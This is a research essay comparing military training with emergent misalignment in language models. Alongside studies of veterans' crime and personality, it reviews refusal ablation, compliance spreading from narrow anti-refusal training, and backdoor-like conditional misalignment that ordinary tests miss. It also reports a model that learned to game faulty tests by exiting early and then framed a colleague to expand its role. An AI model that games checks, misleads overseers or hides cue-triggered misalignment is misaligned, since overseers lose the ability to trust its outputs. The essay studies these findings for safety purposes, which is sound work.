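Courts, like armies, do legitimate work that sets off refusals. Clerks and judges at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries, and their criminal cases include detailed accounts of sexual abuse. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablation reduced Llama 3.3's refusal rate on this work from 6.8% to zero and hardly changed the quality of its translations.

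But its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, while its scores on three other tests of ability changed by less than one point. Ablation has repeatedly lowered TruthfulQA scores, including in studies by Arditi, FitzGerald and Halloran, so the drop is probably a real effect of ablation, but a lower score isn't evidence of deception.

Other results count against a general loss of honesty. Halloran's ablated models didn't add more unsupported claims to their summaries. In the Swiss study, one of the language models used as judges found that the original model had left out or softened explicit details in 12.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.7% after ablation. The study's judges often disagreed about what counted as softening, but Wuhrmann and colleagues also read some of the summaries and found that the original model had sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence. The ablated model's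 summary would therefore be more useful to a human judge.

### Compliance that spreads

The more consistent side effect of removing refusals is that the model complies with other harmful requests. Wuhrmann and colleagues wanted a model that would translate court documents. Their ablated Llama also complied with 55.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 14.5%. A publicly available ablated version of the same model complied with 82.5%.

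In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tried to remove refusals on only one subject. They collected a model's own refusals on that subject and trained it to make those replies less likely, without showing it any harmful answers to imitate. They did this separately for cybersecurity and for a broader category they called safety. The table shows how often one of their models, Mistral 7B, refused requests on five subjects. For the last column, they also trained it to keep refusing on the other subjects.

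| Subject of the request | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, others reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Toxicity | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |

Removing the cybersecurity refusals affected refusals on safety but had little effect on the other subjects in the table. Removing the safety refusals affected nearly every subject, and the model then refused cybersecurity requests less often than the targeted safety requests. Mushtaq and colleagues found a likely reason in the model's activations. Early in the network, its representation of safety overlapped broadly with the other subjects, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety.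 A developer could check for such overlap before deciding which refusals to remove. Reinforcing refusals on the other subjects also helped, although those on bias and privacy recovered only partly.

Kabir and Tiganj saw compliance spread after even less training. They rewarded models for complying with eight harmful requests from a single category, such as deception or violent extremism, and then tested them on 16 categories. The models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmful compliance and were only slightly more compliant in the category they had trained on. The models trained on privacy were the main exception.

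Mushtaq and colleagues measured only refusals, though they describe their result as emergent misalignment. They showed that a model may comply with harmful requests on subjects its trainers never meant to unlock, but not that it will do harm unasked, as the insecure-code model did. The difference matters because a model that turns malicious puts even well-meaning users at risk, while one that only complies more widely leaves the decision to do harm with the user.

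Soldiers can fail in both ways. A soldier who has learned to shoot the enemy on command might also shoot prisoners on command, or kill a neighbour after coming home. The claim that veterans are safe concerns only the second failure, so even criminal records showing that veterans never hurt anyone at home wouldn't establish that they could still refuse an unlawful order. For a military model, losing the ability to refuse is the more pressing concern, because there is much stronger evidence that compliance spreads than that malice does.

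Removing refusals might also make a model easier to corrupt later. OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong information or writing insecure code, and the model became broadly misaligned. The harmful rewards caused the misalignment, but the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version, so a model without refusals was evidently more susceptible to them. An army that removes a model's refusals and keeps training it for other tasks would need to recheck the model's conduct after each round.

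## What keeps trained harm within its context

A model that complies on subjects its trainers never meant to unlock has learned what to do but not when to do it. Psychologists call learning the "when" discrimination learning. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking a disc while a green light is on, and nothing for pecking while a red light is on. Before long it pecks only under the green light. The difference between two rates measures how firmly the behaviour is tied to the cue:

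strength of the tie = P(response | cue present) − P(response | cue absent)

The score is a pigeon's pecking rate on green trials minus its rate on red ones. A pigeon that pecks on 90% of green trials and 5% of red ones scores 0.85, and one that pecks on 90% of both scores zero, even if it has learned to peck well.

The bird needs trials of both kinds, because it would not learn that colour matters if the light were always green. It will also peck under a yellowish green light, but less often the further the colour is from the one it trained on.

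### Learning when not to fire

On Grossman's pop-up range, recruits are supposed to shoot every man-shaped target. A recruit who had only this training would learn to shoot at people whether or not they were enemies.

Shoot/don't-shoot drills supply the missing trials. Some of the figures carry weapons and others are civilians or comrades, and the recruit fails if he hits one of the latter. The cue to shoot is then an armed and threatening person rather than just a human outline. On this reading, part of the discipline that Grossman calls the safeguard is being trained to hold fire when that cue is absent.

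Knowing whom to spare isn't enough if a shooter can't stop after starting to pull the trigger. In 2015 the psychologist Adam Biggs and two colleagues tested whether people could get better at stopping. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, 88 people used a pistol-shaped controller to play a Nintendo Wii game in which they cleared rooms of gunmen. Every room held at least three gunmen and one unarmed civilian. Players lost points for hitting a civilian, and hitting five ended the scenario in failure. They also took a stop-signal test, which measures how well someone can halt a response that has already begun. The worse they did on it, the more civilians they tended to shoot.

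Biggs and his colleagues then randomly assigned 57 of the players to three hours of computer exercises over three days. Some practised withholding responses, while the others practised visual search. When they all played again, the first group shot fewer civilians than before and the second group had not changed. The first group also hit more of the right targets, according to Biggs in Neuroscience News' *Avoiding Civilian Casualties With Help of Brain Training*, so the improvement wasn't just a general reluctance to fire.

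The result shows that people can learn to shoot more readily and to stop more reliably at the same time, so military training may add an inhibition, whether or not it removes one. It doesn't show that the exercises would save civilians in a real town six months later. The US Army paid for the research, but the players were young adults in a laboratory, nobody was shooting at them, and the final game took place on the last day of the study.

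Anti-refusal training often teaches a model to comply without teaching it when to refuse. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small Qwen model to accept harmful requests with no special instructions in the prompt. It went from accepting none to accepting all. When they added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, it still accepted 26.2%. The instruction worked most of the time, but an army would not keep a soldier who ignored a quarter of the orders to hold fire.

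### Poison only in the fish

The poisoned-recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is a nearly pure case of discrimination learning. They generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with a dangerous ingredient, and ordinary recipes for 3,000 other dishes, such as pierogi. The baked cod called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves, and the anchovy pizza for a pinch of hemlock. The researchers combined the two kinds of recipe into training sets in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

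They tested the models on the usual eight questions, none of them about cooking, and on versions that mentioned fish or the sea. The table gives three of the results for GPT-4o after training on the 20% set.

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
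| Being bored on a road trip (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains some cue from the training, as it does here. The rates are low, but a developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have found no misalignment.

The model had learned about fish as food, but it also reacted to fishing boats and shipping jobs, much as pigeons respond to cues that resemble the one they were trained on. Its responses also broadened, from poisoned food to bad advice about careers at sea, which is more worrying.

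The harm also spread more easily in GPT-4.1. It gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous, and more as the share rose, although the same contrast had contained the harm in the other model.

### Insecure code among good answers

In the recipes, the good and bad examples had the same form. Real training sets are more varied, so Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure-code examples with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight questions both with no special instructions and with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code. In a further experiment, they trained a model first on the insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign conversations.

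| Training | Model | Misaligned, no instructions | Misaligned, coding-style instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

One benign example in ten was enough to make the models look nearly harmless in ordinary conversation, but it mostly hid the misalignment. Raising the benign share from 10% to 80% barely changed GPT-4o's answers under the coding-style instruction. The benign conversations seem to have taught the models when not to misbehave, much as the red light teaches the pigeon when not to peck.

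Benign training afterwards worked far better than mixing benign examples in with the harmful ones. Only 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were still bad, all of them on two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues stress that some bad behavior survived, and the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The order of training evidently matters, and a developer who suspects that a model has learned something harmful would do better to retrain it on benign data than to rely on good examples in the same set.

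Some of the cues were ones that a tester would not think of. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on data that included bad advice about computer security, became misaligned when the user asked for an explanation suitable for a complete beginner, the kind of user least able to recognise a bad answer.

### Permission as a boundary

Soldiers are limited by authorisation as well as by what they see through the sight. Their government tells them that killing the enemy is lawful, and their officers order it. According to the argument from authorisation, this keeps the training from changing how they behave elsewhere, because a man who kills on the orders of a legitimate authority has no reason to conclude that he is a murderer or to act like one. The insecure-code model had no such permission to hide flaws from its users.

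The original emergent misalignment study included a control that tests this argument quite directly. It kept the same insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this educational set gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. The persona account predicts this result, since only the requests had changed.

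In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect without rewriting the requests. They began every training example with a sentence that asked for the unwanted behaviour or described it, then removed that sentence for testing. In a harmless demonstration, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the added sentence was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often kept the capitals. The sentence had already made Spanish answers likely, so training did less to change the model's usual language.

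The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise removed nearly all of the emergent misalignment that otherwise followed from training on insecure code, examples of cheating, or unpopular tastes in music and art. A bland sentence about writing code for users had no such effect, although it closely resembled a longer one that worked. Tan and colleagues suggest that the right sentence makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure on the whole model to change.

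These models still wrote insecure code when the sentence was removed. Inoculation had stopped the training from affecting other behaviour, but it hadn't confined the trained behaviour. The military counterpart would be an otherwise decent veteran who still fired at figures that appeared suddenly in front of him.

Calling a model evil is also an odd way to give it permission, and no army teaches recruits to kill by telling them they are wicked. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used wording closer to what soldiers hear. They gave a Llama model 103 programming problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail, and rewarded it for passing. The model learned to cheat, for example by making the program exit before any test could run. It then became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, such as one in which it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. They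 told other copies during training that cheating was acceptable "in this case". Those copies cheated too, but their misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny mention that another group, working with different models, found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

The researchers also tried giving permission in advance. Before the reward training, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, models trained on the documents were more misaligned than those given no permission of any kind, with overall misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

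This is awkward for anyone who hopes to protect a model by explaining things to it beforehand, as Kilner wants leaders to do for soldiers. Jose and Stastny think the model already associated cheating with bad character, and the documents strengthened this association instead of replacing it as intended. Recruits, by contrast, have grown up with the idea that a soldier who kills can be a good person, so an officer who explains why a war is just doesn't have to overturn what they already believe.

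### Permission or just a familiar sentence?

A sentence placed before every training example is also a cue, and the model may be tying its behaviour to those words regardless of their meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by training models with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. Some of these sentences also reduced misalignment. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant sentence worked, while an inoculation prompt lost its effect when they reworded it for each example. If the effect came only from the prompt's meaning, rewording shouldn't have mattered.

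Riché and Warncke used fairly weak models and trained each one once, and other results suggest that meaning does matter. The requests in the educational set were worded in many ways, so no single phrase could have served as the cue. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, which tested three models of 6.9 billion parameters, found that inoculation cut misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and that sentences describing the bad behaviour reduced it more than placebo sentences did. Permission seems to work partly by explaining the behaviour and partly by serving as a cue. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, and the balance probably varies between experiments.

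Some markers confine a behaviour to its training context much better than others, even when they don't explain the behaviour. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained 120 models, each under one of 15 standing instructions, to do things such as mention goblins or flatter the user. They then compared how often a model did this under its training instruction and under others, the same measure used for the pigeon. A model trained to mention goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them under the other instructions too. Generally, the more an instruction moved the model's activations away from those of its ordinary assistant persona, the more it confined the behaviour to that instruction. The correlation was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

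In a further test, they trained a model to respond to a "playful" instruction as it would with no instruction. When they then taught it to flatter users under that instruction, the difference in flattery between the training context and other contexts fell from 26 percentage points to 5.6. This is better evidence than the correlation, because they deliberately made the model's behaviour in the two contexts more similar and the flattery spread. It suggests that military developers could help contain harmful skills by teaching them under an instruction that makes the model behave very differently from an everyday assistant. Armies separate military from civilian life in a somewhat similar way, with uniforms, ranks and living apart from civilians, although they have other reasons for these practices.

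### What brings the harm back

Harmful behavior that training has tied to a cue can reappear when the cue returns. Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational models by wrapping the usual questions in a request for class materials, adding that the purpose was legitimate and that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and in one of them it wrote that women belong in the kitchen. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on sound code gave no misaligned answers. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so permission had worked almost completely in that model but had left misalignment in GPT-4.1 that the cue could bring out.

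Inoculated models are easier to prompt into misaligned answers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice, with the sentence about a malicious, evil assistant in front of every example. After training, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without the sentence and 48.1% of the time with it. The 48.1% may overstate the hidden damage, since the sentence is an explicit instruction to be malicious.

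Innocent instructions are a fairer test, and some of them can also bring out misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, then told it that it was a direct, honest assistant. It became misaligned, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on sound code did not. Tan and colleagues had already found that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back.

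Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would, for instance by naming Wagner as its favourite composer, using 90 such examples mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question came in the same format as the training examples. Inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" made that answer rare or absent in most of their training runs. But when they restored the instruction, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. It also did so at substantial rates when they told it never to adopt unexpected characters.

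An army would be in serious trouble if the order to hold fire made its soldiers shoot. The model, though, may have reacted more to the instruction's wording and general subject than to what it required. Other wordings contained the behavior better. When the inoculation asked for the kind of answer a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, only close paraphrases of it brought back the Hitler persona.

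Kwon and colleagues offer a way to predict which instructions will be dangerous. They recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer, and measured how similar these were under a new instruction and during the inoculated training. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the instructions. The activations haven't been shown to cause the misbehaviour, but they could help a tester find cues that look harmless to a human reader.

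In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) came closer than anyone else has to giving a model a concept like "war". They invented a word for a quarantine setting and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave there, for research purposes, but behave well everywhere else. They then trained it to give risky advice while telling it that it was in quarantine. The explanation helped keep the misalignment within that setting. Outside quarantine, the model's average rate of misalignment on subjects other than the advice was 17%, compared with 41% for a model given the same instruction without the documents.

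However, ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well, and the method didn't work reliably in a smaller model or a larger one. Instructions that merely resembled the quarantine setting raised misalignment again, even with a purpose-made word and a long explanation of what the word permitted.

Some kinds of training cause less misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. With the instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. After training on its own answers, it was also no longer affected by innocent or opposite instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning behind each wrong answer, such as the observation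 that the user wanted one. Examples with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so part of the improvement came from something else. Still, a model seems to keep to an exception better when its training includes the reason for it.

### Orders, rules of engagement and enemies

The limits on a soldier's use of force seem different in kind, at least on paper. Rules of engagement, the instructions that tell soldiers when they may use force, depend on what people are doing as well as on how they look. An enemy soldier who is fighting is a lawful target, but he stops being one once he surrenders, even though he wears the same uniform. A soldier may also fire only if all three conditions are met: there is a war, an order or rule covers the situation, and an enemy is in front of him. In the models, by contrast, one loosely similar cue was often enough to trigger the harmful behavior.

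The soldier also knows the reason for his boundary. He can explain why he may shoot a gunman but not a prisoner, and he can apply that reasoning in situations his drills didn't cover. The recipe model had no reason for making cod recipes poisonous but not pierogi recipes. Its training data contained only a pattern, with nothing to show how far it extended, and the model applied it to shipping jobs too.

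But armies drill their soldiers because there may be no time to think about reasons. The people who played Biggs's game knew they were supposed to spare civilians, but they shot some because they couldn't stop in time. If Grossman is right about how fear works, a soldier under fire depends even more on shapes and sudden movements. He may have a well-reasoned boundary between whom to shoot and whom to spare, yet act for half a second on one as superficial as the model's.

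Models also aren't limited to superficial boundaries. The results with requested code and with reasoning suggest that they can make some use of an explanation. But none of these experiments gave a model a boundary like the soldier's. Researchers could train a model to help with attacks on lawful targets and to decline otherwise similar requests about prisoners or civilians, then check how it applied the distinction to new cases. The results would be better evidence about military models than the results with fish recipes.

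If soldiers were like the model in the recipe experiment, the damage from their training would appear as misconduct in war or in civilian situations that reminded them of combat. Crime figures for veterans as a group might not show it.

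## Whether the effects of military training stay in the military

Crime figures are still the best available test of Grossman's claim that trained soldiers are no more violent at home than other men. Since about 2010, economists and psychiatrists have matched military files with police, court and prison records, sometimes for more than 100,000 men.

All soldiers train, but only some deploy to a war zone, fewer fight there, and fewer still kill anyone. During the Vietnam War, Australia conscripted 63,735 men but sent only 18,654 of them to Vietnam. If training makes men violent at home, the conscripts who trained and stayed in Australia should have committed more violent crimes than men who never served. If only the men who fought became more violent, the cause is more likely to be their experience of the war or the kind of men the army sends to fight.

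### Why veterans and civilians are hard to compare

*Violent offending by UK military personnel deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan* (Macmanus, Dean and colleagues, 2013) linked 13,856 randomly selected serving and former members of the British forces to national police records. Of the men, 11.0% had a record for a violent offence, from threats to serious assault or worse. The figure for civilian men was 8.7%, according to King's College London's *UK military personnel at increased risk of violent offending*. Among men under 30 the gap was much wider, at 20.6% for the military and 6.7% for civilians.

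These figures cover a man's whole life, including the years before he enlisted, so they contradict Grossman's claim less clearly than they seem to. Violence before joining was one of the strongest predictors of violent offending, along with youth and low rank. The servicemen were also less likely than civilians to have a criminal record of any kind, so the army had not simply recruited or produced criminals.

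Only 4.7% of the servicemen over 45 had a record for violence, a lower share than among the younger men. A man's lifetime record can't shrink with age, so the older men must have differed from the younger ones in some way, or grown up when the police recorded less.

Prison figures are also hard to interpret, because they can be used to support opposing views of veterans. *Soldier, civilian, criminal*, a study of former servicemen in prison, notes that they are less likely to offend than the general population but are the largest known occupational group in prison. Both can be true because the armed forces have employed a great many men. Former servicemen make up an estimated 3.5% of prisoners in England and Wales, most commonly imprisoned for violent or sexual offences.

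The kind of person who enlists also changes over time. When the US Army ran short of recruits in the 2000s, it accepted lower test scores and granted more waivers for past felony convictions. Armies also choose whom to send to war. A commander may take his best soldiers and leave behind those with family problems. *Effects of deployment on mental health in modern military forces*, a review of studies that followed soldiers over time, reports that soldiers who deployed but saw no combat were often in better mental health than those who had stayed at home. Selection probably helps to explain this difference, since being in a war zone is unlikely to have improved their mental health.

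### Men who trained but did not fight

A draft lottery avoids most of these problems. When a government chooses conscripts by drawing numbers, the men it chooses and the men it passes over are alike on average. But some of the chosen men fail the medical examination or get an exemption, and some of the others volunteer. Economists therefore compare everyone whose number came up with everyone whose number didn't, and divide the difference in crime by the difference in service:

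effect of serving = (crime rate if drawn − crime rate if not drawn) / (share serving if drawn − share serving if not drawn)

Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2011), in *Conscription and Crime*, applied this method to Argentina, where the lottery used the last three digits of each man's identity number. Their main analysis covered about 1.2 million men born between 1958 and 1962. Those with eligible numbers were 65.9 percentage points more likely to serve, and 0.18 points more likely to have a criminal record:

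0.0018 / 0.659 ≈ 0.0027

Service therefore raised a man's chance of ever facing prosecution or conviction by 0.27 percentage points, from 6.8% to about 7.07%.

Conscription did make these men slightly more likely to offend. If the cause were learning to kill, we would expect more violent crime. However, more detailed records from 2000 to 2005 show increases in property crime and in white-collar crime such as fraud, which weapons training does not teach. They show no clear effect on murder, sexual attacks, threats or the use of weapons, although they gave the type of crime in only 37% of cases and so could have missed a small effect on something as rare as murder.

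Galiani and colleagues think the more likely cause is that conscription delayed men's entry into work. Former conscripts were somewhat less likely to have formal jobs, at least in the larger of the two samples. Crime also rose more among men whose lottery numbers made them eligible for the navy, which kept conscripts for two years instead of one. The navy may have differed in other ways, but an army that wanted to prevent this harm would do better to help its veterans find work than to change its weapons training.

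The Australian evidence is closer to a test of training alone. Australia chose conscripts by drawing dates of birth, and none of those in the last three groups went to Vietnam. They had ten weeks of recruit training, about three months learning the work of their corps, and a similar period with their unit. Siminski, Ville and Paull (2013), in *Does the Military Train Men to Be Violent Criminals?*, compared their later convictions with those of men whose birthdays were not drawn. The court records came from Australia's three largest states and covered 1994 to 2010.

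The best estimate was that training had reduced violent crime by 36%, which is suspiciously large and could easily be due to chance. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is more useful, and it excluded any increase of more than 3.6%. The limit was 6.9% in another version of the calculation and 15% in a version that included all 15 groups, some of whose men had gone to Vietnam. The final article, *Does the military turn men into criminals?* (Siminski, Ville and Paull, 2016), reports no effect of military service on any category of crime and excludes increases above 11%. None of these estimates suggests that service made men more violent.

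However, the men were between 41 and 65 when the courts dealt with these offences. Training could have made them more violent at 22 without affecting these records. Siminski and colleagues claim only to have ruled out a substantial permanent effect.

The Australian army also trained its conscripts differently from the American army. In 1967 the Americans introduced Quick Kill, a method that taught soldiers to shoot instantly and by instinct. The Australians tested it and decided in 1969 not to adopt it, because they put more weight on accurate marksmanship. An Australian training report of 1970 added that the method was often hard to use in their part of Vietnam, where a soldier had to identify his target, or at least rule out friendly troops and civilians, before he fired. The Australians had introduced a more realistic shooting range in 1958, but they still wanted soldiers to check their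 targets before firing. Because their conscripts learned restraint along with shooting, their experience can't show what conditioning would have done without restraint, which is what Grossman fears in video games.

### Deployment, combat and killing

To measure the effect of going to war, a study needs to compare soldiers who have all had the training. *The Effects of Combat Deployments on Veterans' Outcomes* (Bruhn, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares 157,415 men who joined US Army combat brigades in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Career managers assign new soldiers to brigades based on a few characteristics, and the soldiers have almost no say. Some brigades left for Iraq or Afghanistan soon after a recruit arrived, while others left later or not at all, so the assignments worked much like a lottery.

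About 2.4% of the men had been in prison within eight years of joining their first brigade. An average deployment of ten months raised that figure by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.6, so the study can't rule out an increase of up to a quarter in the share of men imprisoned. Its estimate for misconduct serious enough to end a soldier's career is more precise and rules out an increase of more than 1.4%.

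Some deployments were much more dangerous than others. Bruhn and colleagues measured the danger by the share of other new soldiers in the same brigade who were killed or wounded in combat, which averaged 2.5%. Soldiers from the hardest-hit brigades were not clearly more likely to go to prison, which counts against the idea that violence in war makes men violent afterwards. An increase of 3.5 percentage points in the casualty rate, a substantial difference between brigades, raised imprisonment by no more than about 0.23 points.

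The same deployments clearly harmed the soldiers. An average deployment raised the share of men receiving disability payments for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by 12.8 percentage points, though some of this increase may reflect rules that make it easier for men who have been in a war zone to qualify. There was no comparable increase in the number who went to prison.

Imprisonment is a crude measure of violence because many violent men never go to prison. The British study used criminal records, which include less serious offences, and it did find an effect of combat. Deployment to Iraq or Afghanistan made no difference on its own. But among men who had deployed, 6.3% of those in combat roles had a record of violent offending, compared with 2.4% of those in other roles. After adjusting for other differences between the two groups, MacManus and colleagues estimated that the men in combat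 roles offended at a 53% higher rate (hazard ratio 1.53).

A 53% increase sounds alarming, but it starts from a low base. Of 1,000 men in non-combat roles, about 24 offended. For rare events a hazard ratio is close to a simple ratio of risks, so a combat role would raise this number to

24 × 1.53 ≈ 37

Combat raised the risk of violent offending by half. That is 13 more violent offenders per 1,000 men, and 963 men with no violent offence on record. The hazard ratio's margin of error runs from 1.15 to 2.03, so the number of additional offenders could be as low as 4 or as high as 25 per 1,000.

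The calculation also gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. The men in combat roles actually had about 63 offenders per 1,000, 39 more than the others. The adjustment reduces that gap to 13, so the other differences that the researchers took into account explain about two thirds of it. Differences they didn't measure may explain some of the rest.

Criminal records also miss a good deal of violence. *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*, a review, cites an earlier study in which nearly 13% of British personnel were violent after deployment. In that study, personnel in combat roles had about twice the odds of being violent, even after adjustment for antisocial behaviour before enlistment.

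Evidence from the Vietnam War also suggests that combat matters. Siminski and colleagues describe two American studies. Rohlfs compared groups of veterans and found more violence in those that had seen heavier combat. Lindo and Stoecker used the draft lottery and found that service increased violent crime, but only in the years soon after it. Both sets of estimates were imprecise. The Australian result relies on the court records of middle-aged men, which would not show an effect that faded within a few years.

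The British and American findings on Iraq and Afghanistan are harder to reconcile. The American study has the stronger design because it compares men in the same job whom the army assigned almost at random. The British study has the more sensitive measure, but it compares infantrymen with men in other jobs, such as mechanics, and adjusts statistically for the differences between them. The most plausible reading is that combat modestly increases violence at home, mostly below the level that leads to prison. Better information about the men before they enlisted might also shrink the British effect further.

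None of these figures isolates the effect of killing. A soldier in a combat role may never kill anyone, and a driver in a non-combat role may kill someone in an ambush. A list of traumatic events doesn't show how many people a soldier has shot either. So if combat veterans are somewhat more violent, the cause could be having killed, having nearly died, having watched friends die, or months of fear.

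Bruhn and colleagues found that deployment did not make soldiers more likely to face a military investigation or demotion. This is mildly reassuring, but an investigation normally requires someone to report the offence, and a frightened villager may have nobody to tell. The count also combines all offences, so it can't show how soldiers treated prisoners and civilians.

### Changes in character

Military training could make a man harsher without leading him to break the law. The closest human test of whether it changes general character comes from Germany, where young men once had to choose between civilian service and nine months in the armed forces. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, a 2012 study, Joshua Jackson and colleagues gave some of these men personality tests before and after their service.

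The men who chose the army were already less agreeable (less warm and cooperative), less anxious and less open to new experiences than the rest. To account for this, the researchers matched 241 recruits with 628 men in civilian service who had had similar personalities beforehand (Fradera, 2012, *Be all you can be*). Two years later, both groups had become more agreeable, as young men usually do, but the recruits' scores had risen by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for the civilians.

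The recruits were less agreeable by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too small a difference to notice in any one man. The difference remained several years later, when many had gone to university or started work. Most of them had seen no combat, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man*, so trauma is an unlikely explanation.

The army may not have caused the whole difference. Civilian service may have made the other men kinder, in which case the recruits only missed out on that benefit. Matching also can't remove every difference between men who choose the army and men who refuse it.

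The other traits bear on Grossman's idea that discipline keeps soldiers safe. Both recruits and civilians became more conscientious, and the recruits' increase was no larger. Conscientiousness isn't quite the same as military discipline, but it includes self-control and reliability, which armies often claim to teach. At least in this study, the recruits would apparently have gained as much of both in two years of civilian life.

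Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, used the same randomised Argentine lottery as Galiani and colleagues, but asked men about their characters and opinions. They sent a survey to about 19,000 men in 2018, 24 to 42 years after the men could have served, and received 1,133 complete replies. The invitation did not mention conscription.

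In their descriptions of themselves, the former conscripts scored 5.4 percentage points lower on tolerance and 4.4 points higher on belligerence. Service had much larger effects on political beliefs, raising support for a right to bear arms by 14.6 points and support for compulsory military service by 17 points. It also raised acceptance of coups against elected governments by 18.3 points, from a base of under 7%.

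Only 6% of the men replied, so they may not be typical of Argentine men, but there is little sign that the lottery affected who replied. About the same share of the men who replied had eligible lottery numbers as in the population, and those with eligible and ineligible numbers had similar family backgrounds. A more important doubt is how far the result applies elsewhere, since Argentina's army had overthrown the government in 1976. Men who served under the dictatorship didn't differ measurably from those who served later, although a survey of this size could miss such a difference.

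This result is the closest the human evidence comes to emergent misalignment. A year of military service changed men's views on matters unrelated to handling a rifle, much as training on archaic bird names led a model to describe the United States as it was in the nineteenth century. The men seem to have taken on some of a soldier's outlook, but Galiani and colleagues found no clear increase in violent crime among men from the same lottery.

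But the Argentine army taught its recruits more than one narrow lesson. They lived under military rules for at least a year, surrounded by people with military opinions, and may have learned those opinions directly. A language model that expresses contempt for humanity after training on examples of insecure code has generalised much further from what its trainers showed it. To find out whether shooting practice alone changes a man's politics, researchers would have to separate its effects from those of living in the military, which no draft lottery has allowed them to do.

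### Conditioning, trauma, alcohol or selection

The effects of training seem to spread to soldiers' attitudes, but any spread to violence at home appears mainly after combat and in a small minority. Conditioning alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because the Australian conscripts who were trained, mostly as infantrymen, but stayed at home showed no lasting increase in violent crime. In the British study, though, men in combat roles had probably had more training in shooting people than other soldiers, as well as more experience of war, so conditioning could account for part of their higher rate of offending.

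The last column of the table uses the British figures to compare some of the other explanations. It gives the estimated share of the violent offenders that each factor would account for if its hazard ratio measured a causal effect. For example, 120 of the 275 offenders misused alcohol. Dividing 120 by the hazard ratio of 2.16 gives about 56 who would have offended anyway, which leaves 64, or 23% of the total.

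| Factor | Offended, with the factor | Offended, without it | Adjusted hazard ratio | Share of offenders it might account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat role | 6.3% | 2.4% | 1.53 | 17% |
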